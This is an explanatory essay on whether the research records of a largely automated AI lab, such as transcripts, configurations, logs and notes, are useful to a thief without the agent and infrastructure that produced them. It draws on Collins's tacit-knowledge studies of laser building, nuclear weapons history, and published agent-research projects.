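# Are an automated AI lab's research records usable without the agent that produced them?

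## Research records, the agent and the lab's infrastructure

Research records are the code, configurations, logs, notes and experiment results that research leaves behind. Where AI systems do much of the research, the records also include transcripts, which save a system's instructions, reasoning and actions in sequence, along with the outputs that came back. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up the work of improving AI systems. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, reserve "fully automated" for a process that AI systems run from end to end. An automated AI lab lies somewhere between those two. Anyone with access to its records can copy them, and what the lab should guard most closely depends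 partly on how useful a copy is without the AI system that produced it.

### How an automated project runs

A research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. In an invented example, a researcher wonders whether the warm-up in their lab's training recipe wastes compute. The recipe is the set of choices, such as data, step sizes and batch sizes, by which the lab trains its models. The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the size of each learning step rises gradually from near zero. The researcher tells an agent to find out whether a warm-up shorter than the present 2,000 steps gives a lower error on the lab's small test model for the same compute, using at most forty training runs.

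The scaffolding, also called a harness, is the prompts, tools, memory files and control code wrapped around the model. It adds this instruction to a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for every task, and passes the whole text to the model. The model's first output is a proposal to try four warm-up lengths, with two runs each. The agent then writes the configuration files and a script to launch the runs. Two runs crash. The agent traces the fault to a caching option that fails on one type of machine, switches the option off and starts those two runs again.

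Judging the results takes longer. A warm-up of 500 steps does 0.6 per cent better than the old setting, but runs that differ only in their random starting point vary by almost as much. The agent therefore repeats the comparison from six more starting points for each setting, and the gain holds. A last round of four runs at half the batch size (the number of training examples the model processes per step) shows no gain. The agent stops after 26 runs and writes a two-page summary that recommends the shorter warm-up for large batches only.

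The lab now has a very long transcript, a launch script, 26 configuration files, 26 logs, a table of scores and the summary. It also has one new line in a memory file, which the scaffolding loads at the start of later sessions. The line is an instruction to switch caching off on that type of machine.

Without that line, the next session would probably hit the same crash. A language model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, do not change while it works. During a session, the model has only what training put into the weights and the text in its context window, the limited span of text it can take in at once. The next session starts from the same weights without that text, so it has no trace of the warm-up project unless the scaffolding loads one. Long sessions have a milder form of this problem, because work that no longer fits in the window survives only in the summaries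 or files the scaffolding keeps.

After six months on a project, a human researcher knows a good deal that she never wrote down. An agent does not, so whatever has to carry over must be written to a file or trained into the weights of a later model, for instance by using old transcripts as training material. The findings of the warm-up project therefore end up in files. The skill used in the project, such as treating a gain of 0.6 per cent as possible noise, was in the weights before the project began. The argument that a thief would gain little from the records depends on that skill not being stolen with them.

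### How much of the research agents did by late 2026

The nonprofit Epoch AI rates this kind of work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The warm-up project would be at about AL4.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company put 26 per cent of its AI R&D at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. Claude was not working fully autonomously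 in any area that the company measured. The ratings are Anthropic's own and come from a prototype index that, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it built by examining internal work records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI made a differently worded claim in the same month. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of them big enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale a system up. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases, from choosing research directions through building code and running experiments to communicating findings, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road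 to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that high-level planning by agents remained rare. The agents still did 3.1 agent-workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026) reports that, over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

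METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, largely because researchers used the models as assistants. People remained in control, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a lot. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives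 the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. He had an obvious business reason to withhold them, but his second reason makes sense only if a written description can be of real use to a competitor without the agent.

Some of an automated lab's know-how is held by its staff rather than in its files or its agents. If a researcher corrects an agent during a session, the transcript includes the correction, but her decision over lunch to drop a line of work may not be recorded anywhere. Such a lab also produces so many records that its employees cannot have read most of them. Raj reported that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, and that an automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 cases reached a human.

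### What a thief could hold

A thief could have the records, the agent, the infrastructure, or some combination of them. The agent consists of weights and scaffolding, which the lab may store in different places and a thief may take separately. The infrastructure consists of the lab's compute, data, internal software and evaluation suites (the tests it uses to score its models).

| File or system | Belongs to | Where the line blurs |
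|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Records | Contains the system prompt and the outputs of internal tools |
| Launch script, configurations, logs, scores, summary | Records | The script calls internal software that sits elsewhere |
| Weights of the small test models | Records | They are weights, but the agent does not run on them |
| Weights of the research agent | Agent | A training project may produce the next agent's weights |
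| System prompt, tools, memory files, control code | Agent (scaffolding) | Memory files hold findings as well as instructions |
| Compute, training data, internal training software | Infrastructure | Logs may show samples of the data |
| Evaluation suite | Infrastructure | Scoring code may sit in the project's repository |

System prompts are the most common case that is hard to classify. They function as scaffolding, and a lab may keep the master copy in a separate, more secure place. But a complete transcript begins with the text the model received, so anyone who takes the transcript also takes a copy of the prompt. A transcript also records each tool call with its input and output, but the program behind the tool stays on the lab's systems.

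Evaluation code divides in a similar way. Researchers tend to keep the script that computes a score in the same repository (the shared, versioned folder of a project's code) as the experiment it scores, so anyone who copies the repository gets the script too. The held-out test questions and the service that runs thousands of tests in parallel are usually somewhere else. Someone who steals "the records alone" will therefore often get some scaffolding as text and some infrastructure as code. How much they get depends partly on where the lab keeps its files.

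### What counts as an insight

The most valuable thing in these files is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves the efficiency, performance, deployability or a similar desirable feature of AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. It includes discoveries about training (architectures, ways to clean data), techniques that developers apply after training, and methods for running a finished model better, with scaffolding and harnesses expressly included among these methods. It excludes compute, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a firm has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Under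 this definition, the 500-step warm-up would be a very small algorithmic insight.

One insight can exist in several forms at the same time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so guarding any one of these leaves the others exposed. Insights also differ enormously in size. Some are a prompt format or tuning trick that a person can explain in a few sentences, while others are a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. Size is a poor guide to value, since the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. The researchers see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This is an informed judgement based on a workshop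 with twenty specialists in May 2025, follow-up interviews and a literature scan, and they did not try to measure what the theft of any particular insight would be worth.

RAND lists model weights among the places where an insight can be stored, because a trained model embodies some of the techniques used to make it, though RAND's definition of an insight excludes the weights themselves. When an agent does the research, its weights can also hold tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people or systems use without having stated it, whether or not they could. A lab that moves work from staff to agents therefore moves part of its unwritten knowledge from people's heads into a file.

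The RAND report describes two other properties that affect how valuable an insight is to whoever takes it. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else finds it independently, which can take weeks or years. An insight is also useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, whereas the holder of a stolen weight file can run it immediately.

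### Four grades of use

To call records "usable" settles little until one knows for what. The grades below run from the weakest use to the strongest.

- Understanding a result means learning what the lab tried and what came of it. For the warm-up project the two-page summary is enough.
- Re-running means executing the recorded work again and getting a compatible result. Someone launches the 26 runs afresh and finds the shorter warm-up ahead by about the same margin. Compatible does not mean identical: given the noise between runs, a gain of 0.4 per cent would do and a clear loss would not.
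- Adapting means getting the recorded technique to work on a system other than the one the lab tested it on. Another developer's model has a different size and different batches, and 500 steps may be wrong for it. The developer has to search for its own number, but it knows what to search for and roughly where to begin.
- Extending means using the recorded work to reach a result that it does not contain. A reader might work out why the gain vanishes at small batches, and from that design a training schedule that needs no warm-up.

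Adapting and extending can look alike, since both produce numbers that are not in the records. But a reader who adapts the lab's work takes a change the lab already found worth making and fits it to new circumstances, while a reader who extends it has to decide what is worth trying next.

A reader also doesn't need to reach the grades in order. A person can re-run a script without knowing why it works, and can learn from a negative result, a recorded experiment that did not work, without re-running anything. Someone who reads about the failed round at half the batch size avoids four runs and perhaps a week of wondering.

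The grades require different abilities. Fist and colleagues divide AI research into software engineering, which includes writing the code to design and carry out experiments, and research taste, which means deciding which experiments are worth trying. Re-running is nearly all engineering, while extending depends heavily on taste. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic judged that Claude could already match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement when choosing goals. Fist and colleagues see signs that taste is also improving fast, though the evidence is less clear. They cite a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 per cent improvement in performance, against 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount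 of time. This evidence is limited because it covers one problem and Anthropic ran the test on its own models.

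## The argument that the know-how stays with the agent

Someone who copies the files of the warm-up project learns that a 500-step warm-up beat a 2,000-step one at large batch sizes. To profit from that on another system, she also has to set up a fair comparison, work out why runs crash and tell a real gain from noise, and the files may not teach her any of this. The argument that stolen records are worth little starts from that gap. It has four premises:

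1. Using a research result takes know-how that the records do not contain.
2. In an automated lab, this know-how is in the agent's weights, prompts and scaffolding and in the lab's systems.
3. A thief who takes only the records gets none of it.
4. The thief cannot cheaply make up for the lack from elsewhere.

The conclusion needs all four premises. It doesn't matter where the know-how is if a thief can use a result without it, or if she can buy or build a replacement. Premise 2 leaves out the lab's staff, who also know things that no file contains. Including them would strengthen the argument, because someone who steals the records doesn't get the staff either.

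The "none" in premise 3 has to become "too little", because transcripts include the system prompt. The "cheaply" in premise 4 needs a comparison, and the obvious one is with doing the research oneself. Whether premise 4 holds then depends on the thief. A rival developer with capable agents of its own may already have nearly everything it needs to use the records, while a criminal group that has never trained a model has almost none of it.

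The argument also gets stronger as the intended use gets more ambitious, because extending a project takes more unstated skill than re-running it.

### Tacit knowledge

Premise 1 rests on the idea of tacit knowledge, that people know more than they can tell. The physical chemist and later philosopher Michael Polanyi first applied this idea to scientists, as the sociologist Harry Collins notes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi thought research also relied on tacit knowledge, and that the greatness of a discovery was in proportion to the tacit knowledge that went into choosing the problem. AI researchers would now call this ability to choose problems "taste".

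*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) sorts what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind is tacit merely because nobody has stated it. The person who has it may be keeping it secret, assume that everybody knows it, or not realise that it matters. Another kind is bodily. Physicists can write down the mechanics of balancing on a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride by reading the equations.

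The remaining kind of knowledge belongs to a group. Riding a bicycle through a particular city's traffic requires a sense of what other road users there expect, and those expectations change without anyone announcing it. Keith Taber, who reviewed the book, explains that Collins places such knowledge in society and describes individuals as parasites that feed on it. Collins holds that this knowledge lets people act in ways that depend on reading a social situation, and that animals and machines cannot do this.

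Of these, only knowledge that somebody could state but hasn't can be written down without much loss. The argument about stolen records is therefore strongest if a lab's know-how is mostly bodily or collective, rather than things people didn't bother to write down.

### Copying a laser

Collins's best-known evidence comes from his study of laser building in the early 1970s. In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, announced that it had a gas laser running at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half of that. The TEA laser, as physicists soon called it, was small and inexpensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members in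 depth. He later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. A laser suits this kind of study because it is easy to tell whether a laboratory has succeeded in building one.

Collins spoke to nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The British laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a laser, through visits, phone calls or a transfer of staff. Some laboratories still failed after a visit and had to go back. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

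Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of how a small detail could keep a competent physicist from building a working laser. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor. People who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but it could not show that the lead's length mattered.

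Often the experts did not know what mattered either. A spokesman at Origin told Collins that only long experience let him see that another laboratory's laser ran so well because of its transformer's inductance, which everyone then thought insignificant. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the task impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly by hand from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked.

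The main objection to generalizing from this is that nearly every detail the laboratories lacked would have fitted into a sentence or two, such as "keep this lead short" or "the electrodes need not be precise". The writers left such sentences out partly because they didn't know these things and partly because they didn't want to help. Collins reports that scientists published at least the early articles almost entirely to claim priority, and a member of Origin told him that a published article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. So the readers in his study mostly worked from documents written to claim credit, though some also had internal reports, which weakens the objection a little.

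Collins allowed that a laboratory might build the laser from published sources, if only because it might reinvent the device without reading anything. He also mentioned a later, unusually detailed article with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory set out to build from it, but first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to machine the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether that laser would work.

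Collins's later study of sapphire has a similar pattern and weakness. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories succeeded in repeating the measurements only in 1999, some twenty years later. Collins blames the failure to pass on tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay. *A little knowledge* (2014), a *Nature* editorial on the episode, describes the mistrust between the two sides and calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". A laboratory that doubts a result has less reason to keep trying to repeat it, so missing skill may explain only part of the delay.

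### Nuclear weapons and atomic espionage

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers to conclude that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, the world would have uninvented the bomb in an important, though qualified, sense. A state that resumed the work would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

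MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their case in The Independent. The Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected the difficulty to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium for an atomic bomb. Edward Teller recalled that his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed to Iraq's difficulties in building a weapon, and to designers who said that computer codes did not replace judgement.

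A bomb programme may be slow for many reasons besides a lack of unwritten know-how. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, begins with an incomplete list of what a state needs, which includes fissile material, physicists, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. The time a state took to get a weapon reflects all of these together, so it is weak evidence of how much the unwritten know-how mattered.

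Weapons laboratories have also put some of their know-how into writing once they had a reason to. Gusterson (2005) describes how American designers' knowledge became more carefully codified after nuclear testing ended, as the laboratories tried to train successors who would never see a test. The result was far from complete, and even a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten design teams who were no longer sure the device would work.

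The Soviet bomb is the best-known case of stolen documents that did help. Spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, including methods of enriching uranium and plant designs for the American facility at Oak Ridge. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a copy of the American plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. The alternative, a "gun" that fires one piece of uranium into another, was much simpler, but it needed uranium-235, and the Western Allies controlled the best ore.

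Moscow received the implosion design from two separate spies. The second source mattered because the leaders of the Soviet project feared that the FBI might have planted false information, and they had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. Stalin chose to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. His engineers also had the Smyth Report, the official account of the American bomb project, published five days after Hiroshima. They used it as a checklist of problems and as a primer for thousands of workers new to the field.

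Tacit knowledge could still have been essential to all this. Soviet physicists could read what they received, and their state would build whatever reactors and plants the design required. They would probably have had a bomb within a few years even without the spies, so the documents' value was in saving time. But the case does show that documents can be valuable without containing the know-how. The Soviet Union supplied the know-how itself, so the equivalent of premise 4 was false in its case.

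American officials disagreed about which information would be most useful to a rival. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, cared most about the advanced technical secrets and was content to release the Smyth Report, which gave a general outline of the programme. His critics thought the outline would save a rival more time than the secrets would, and the historian Michael Gordin judges that, for the late 1940s, they were more right than wrong. Similarly, the two-page summary of the warm-up project might save a developer with a strong team more work than the launch script, which its staff could write in an afternoon.

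### Ideas and implementation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a view close to Groves's of what is valuable. In August 2025, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him on the podcast Cheeky Pint and asked how an AI company can keep a commercial lead when its employees go home each evening with its secrets in their heads. Amodei answered that simple ideas, such as changing one element of the transformer, tend to become common knowledge soon or be found independently. He thought that as the field matures, more depends on things that are hard to engineer, a nuisance to do, or dependent on a certain know-how. He said such know-how tends to be collective and harder to leak, which makes it "substantially more defensible". He added that leaks still happened and that Anthropic compartmentalized information to limit them.

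His emphasis had been different a few months earlier, when he warned in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, that many of the field's algorithmic secrets were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The two remarks are compatible, because he told Collison that some secrets are still like that. At the Council he wanted the US government to help protect companies from industrial espionage, while with Collison he was explaining why a company like his could stay ahead.

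A secret that fits in a few lines of code is a clear exception to premise 1, because a competent reader needs little else to use it. The know-how that Amodei finds more defensible supports the argument better, but perhaps not as much as it seems to. He was answering a question about departing employees, who can remember a short formula but not a large training system. Someone who copies a repository gets both. His example of a defensible advantage was something very hard to engineer that Anthropic already "has implemented", and an implementation is code. Some of that code will be in the research records, and the rest will be in the internal software that the records refer to, which a thief with only the records won't have.

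### From laser builders to research agents

MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge only partly applies when the expert is a language model. In a passage reprinted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they define it as knowledge that people have not put into explicit form, and perhaps cannot, and therefore cannot effectively store or transfer by entirely impersonal means. A research agent's sense of when a gain of 0.6 per cent is noise fits the first part of the definition but not the second, because it is in the weights, which are a file that people can store and copy.

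The largest difference between an agent and a laser builder is that the agent's skill can be copied. People pass on know-how slowly. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demands on his time halted his development programme for the whole year. A copy of an agent's weights has all the skill of the original, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. So whether a thief gets the unwritten skill depends on which files she takes. Premise 3 depends on how a lab stores its files and which ones it protects, and it could be true of one lab and false of another.

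An agent also has to rely on its notes where a person can remember. Much like the British laser laboratories, each new session has to continue somebody else's work from written sources alone. It manages this every day, but it has advantages the laboratories lacked, because it runs on the same weights and systems as the session that wrote the notes. A thief's substitute agent would have the notes but not the same weights or systems.

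A substitute agent can, however, fail many times without losing much time or money. Collins estimated that the laboratory defeated by the precise electrodes lost perhaps six months and £2,000 that a conversation would have saved. An agent whose script crashes gets an error message within seconds and can try another setting. Failed copies are informative in human research too. *Replication after Collins*, an ethnographic study of how psychologists repeat one another's experiments, found that attempting a replication makes researchers think about the tacit side of their work, such as skill and experience. Retrying helps least when a mistake doesn't cause a crash. A slightly wrong setting may lower performance by half a per cent, too little to distinguish from noise, or its effect may show up only at the end of a training run too expensive to repeat.

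Collins's scheme carries over to an automated lab better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Knowledge that people in a human lab could state but haven't is easy to find in an automated one. Everyone in a human lab who uses a certain type of machine might know that caching fails on it and not think to tell a visitor, but in the warm-up project that fact is a line in a memory file. Agents may still leave out anything that every session receives automatically, such as the default settings of the lab's internal training software. They have no reason to comment on a default that has never been different, just as nobody thought to specify the length of the capacitor lead.

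Bodily knowledge has no strict equivalent in research on language models, which involves no manual work. The closest thing is the skill in a model's weights. Some of that skill comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of practice that Amodei described on Cheeky Pint as learning by trial and error, and a model without the skill won't necessarily acquire it by reading a transcript. But weights, unlike a body, can be copied, and an agent can often explain its judgement when asked, even if the explanation is incomplete.

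The staff still hold most of the collective knowledge, including a shared sense of which results deserve a larger run and which are curiosities. Agents in the same lab have little that is comparable. Whatever they share beyond their common weights passes between them as prompts, files and messages, all text that the lab can save. Collins would say that a machine cannot have collective knowledge at all. Models trained on a large part of what a society has written are a difficult case for him, but the argument about theft doesn't depend on whether he is right. A thief who takes only the records will miss most of what the staff know collectively. If the thief is another AI developer, its own staff will have read much the same papers and often worked at the same companies.

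### The opposing position

The same facts about agents support a case that the records are worth more than those of any human lab. It also has four steps:

1. The findings of a project have to be in writing, because later sessions depend on them.
2. The lab saves entire sessions, so the records include the failed attempts, the error messages and the fixes as well as the result.
3. What the text lacks is general skill, and any capable agent has that.
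4. A thief can get the use of a capable agent without stealing one.

If these hold, the records are nearly as useful to a well-equipped thief as to the lab. A human lab's notebooks contain what somebody thought worth writing down, and its papers contain what somebody was willing to share, but a transcript doesn't depend on either decision. Such a transcript from Origin would have shown the capacitor on its frame and the type of transformer in every laser that worked, even though nobody there knew that the transformer mattered. A patient reader could have compared the lasers that ran with those that didn't and found the cause without visiting the lab. On this view, the laboratories Collins studied failed because of what scientists chose to write down, and automation removes most of that choice.

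The position has weak points of its own. If a lab saves everything, a thief may have to search an enormous number of transcripts for the few that contain something new, although a substitute agent can do much of the searching. The records also lack the programs behind the agent's tools. The position's most doubtful claim is that the text lacks only general skill.

Both sides agree that the weights hold skill that the records lack, but they disagree about how specific that skill is to the lab. Many models can tell noise from a real gain, so a thief with a good substitute agent would have little trouble supplying that skill, much as Soviet physicists supplied their own physics. But if the producing agent's weights also hold knowledge of the company's training recipe, internal tools and past failures, the agent can take steps that it never needs to explain, and a different agent may get stuck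 on them.

Labs can shift this balance by changing how they train their models. Suppose a lab trains its next model on the transcripts of the warm-up project, along with thousands of others. The new agent might turn off caching on the faulty machines without a memory file telling it to. It might also choose a 500-step warm-up without comparing alternatives, because that worked in the transcripts it learned from. Its own transcripts would then contain the choice but no reason for it. A thief would learn less from them than from the older ones, which include the 26 runs and the crash.

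## What the records contain and what they leave out

The argument that an automated lab's records are highly valuable depends on the lab saving whole sessions, including the failed attempts and the fixes. Some kinds of record preserve all of that and others almost none, so what a thief gains depends on which files she copies. AI companies don't publish their internal research records, but a few smaller projects have released theirs or described them in detail.

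Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe the fullest example in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They had one general-purpose language model work for about ten weeks on improving an unusual type of image classifier. The agent chose and tested roughly a hundred changes, one at a time. People wrote its instructions, decided when it should move to a harder dataset, gave it access to the research literature partway through and corrected its recurring mistakes, such as trying to train models on the wrong machine.

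### Code, configurations and results tables

The final code is the most precise record of a result. It shows exactly what the winning design does, including details that a paper would skip, although it may call internal software that the reader doesn't have. In the image-classifier project, the agent saved each accepted change to the repository as a separate version and undid each rejected one, so a reader could rebuild the successful designs in order but would find no record of the rejected ones.

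Configuration files record the values the code runs with, but not where those values came from. At the end of the project's first phase, the settings included a warm-up of ten epochs (passes through the training data). A reader can't tell from the settings alone whether the agent tested that value or inherited it. The table of experiments shows that the agent had tried five epochs, then ten, then fifteen, and that fifteen was slightly worse than ten.

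That table has a row for each experiment, with a short description, the accuracy, the change from the best earlier design and whether the agent kept the modification. A reader can quickly see where the gains came from. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose by 26.9 percentage points, and 21.4 of those came from the first experiment, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block. But nearly every transformer already has such layers, so a competent rival would learn very little from the row with the largest gain.

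Other rows are hard to interpret. The agent kept one change that raised accuracy by 0.01 points and rejected another with the same gain. Safdar and Saadeldin did not budget for repeat runs of every accepted change, so a reader can't tell which small gains are noise. In the second phase, the agent discarded a design with a reported gain of 2.77 points, which put it above every design the table lists as accepted in that phase. The agent may have had a good reason, such as a limit on the model's size, but the table doesn't give one.

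### Failed runs

A negative result is valuable because it shows a reader where not to look. From its 14th experiment to its 42nd, the agent had little left to gain by changing settings. It kept only 6 of the 29 changes it tried, and those six together added about one percentage point. Anyone with the winning configuration already has all six and doesn't need the failures to find them.

The failures matter once she wants to improve the design further. Most of the 23 rejected changes were sensible things to try, such as a different activation function or stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so without a record of them she would probably repeat many. The project's median run took about two and a half hours, so repeating all 23 would take only about 58 hours. But the longest run took about six days, and 23 runs of that length, one after another, would take about four and a half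 months.

However, a negative result holds only under the conditions of the experiment. In its second phase, the project moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories instead of 10, and to a model nearly four times as large. Three of the agent's earlier conclusions then reversed.

| Training setting | Smaller model, CIFAR-10 | Larger model, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | Removing it, with a related method, gained 0.68 points | Adding a mild version gained 0.77 points |
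| Label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain answers) | Removing it gained 0.13 points | Adding it gained 0.30 points |
| Drop path (skipping parts of the network at random during training) | Removing it gained 0.46 points | Removing it lost 0.60 points |

These figures mostly come from single runs, and Safdar and Saadeldin measured accuracy differently across phases, so scale may not explain all of the reversals. Still, the agent carried its old settings into the new phase without checking them. It corrected them only after a person told it to re-tune, and doing so took several experiments. A thief who applied a lab's negative results to a model of a different size could make the same mistake with nobody there to correct her.

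A run can also fail because of a bug rather than a bad idea. One late experiment lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while the others in that phase each changed it by about half a point at most. A reader can't tell from the one-line description in the table whether the method itself was bad or the agent had implemented it badly.

### Notes, briefs and summaries

The project's log fills some of these gaps. Each entry follows a template with seven fields: a title, the motivation, the published work behind the idea, the exact change, its expected cost, the result with a short interpretation, and whether the agent kept the change. The agent wrote the motivation before it submitted the job, so it could hardly tailor the motivation to the result. Safdar and Saadeldin briefly dropped the template to save tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and report that the agent's decisions got measurably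 worse. Since the full entries helped the agent that wrote them, they will probably help another agent too.

The research brief contains the question, the design constraints, the compute budget, the measure of success and a list of directions that the people in charge thought promising. The agent read that list but left several directions alone until someone prompted it, and instead stayed close to whatever had worked last. Anyone with both the brief and the log can therefore identify ideas that the lab considered but never tested, and that no results table includes.

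Notes can also hold facts about the data that are easy to get wrong. *MRFoundry* (Wang, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes a package of guidance for agents that do magnetic resonance imaging research. For each run, the package's notebook keeps the request, the identity of the input data, software versions, parameters, commands, outputs and unsuccessful attempts. In one entry, the agent recorded that a scan file had a grid of 256 columns, of which the scanner had measured only 195. The agent was testing how well it could reconstruct the image from 110 of the measured columns. Someone who counted from 256 would think that measuring only those 110 would make the scan 2.3 times as fast, when the correct figure is 1.8.

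The entry cites its evidence and includes an instruction to recheck the number for any new dataset. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether such notes improve later work. Their published archive, though carefully prepared, omits the large intermediate data files, and some of its scripts depend on local file paths and private notes, so an outsider has to adapt them.

Summaries are the easiest records to read, and they depend most on the writer's judgement. In the image-classifier project, the log grew too long for the agent to use well, so the agent wrote a short document of "empirical laws" and updated it periodically. Someone who stole the records would probably read that document first. It contains what the agent believed it had learned, including any mistakes, but not the evidence a reader would need to find them.

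### Transcripts

A transcript records how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Bansal and Balaji (2026) published 558 transcripts in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, produced by seven models on tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and the scientific literature. Each step has nine fields, including the model's reasoning, the tool call and its output, any error, the reason for a change of plan and the model's stated confidence. The three leading models had similar success rates, from 84 to 89 per cent, so a results table would show little difference between them. The transcripts show that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per task, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.4, and that most of Claude's errors came from misusing tools.

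The tasks were much shorter than real research projects, and half of the leading models' transcripts have two steps or fewer. The transcripts can also look complete when they are incomplete or misleading. The field for the model's raw output keeps only the first 3,000 characters. In most transcripts the web search was simulated, so the "results" came from the model's own memory, not the web.

### Reasoning that the records lose

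Companies that sell access to models often give customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Where a provider's terms forbid publishing the full text, Bansal and Balaji plan to release an outline of the steps, tool calls and errors. They estimate that the outline has more than 90 per cent of the original's analytical value, but that estimate is for studying how agents behave. Someone trying to continue the research might need the reasoning more.

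A lab that runs its own model can keep everything, including the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI has kept the raw reasoning of at least some of its agents, but to protect its intellectual property it let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) quote only thirty extracts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Records stolen from a company that builds its own models are therefore likely to be more complete than those from a university group that rents one.

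Long sessions also lose detail because the scaffolding summarises whatever no longer fits in the context window. A lab that saves only the current context loses the early reasoning. Saving every exchange as it happens keeps the transcript complete, so a later reader can look up things the agent could no longer see.

The records also contain shorthand. One row in the image-classifier table reads "RMSNorm on H56 clean base". H56 is the number of an earlier experiment, which a reader can look up in the log but can't identify from that row alone. "Clean" is harder to interpret because it refers to something the agent had in mind when it wrote the note. An agent that writes only for itself has little reason to define such words.

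### Reasons that did not drive the decision

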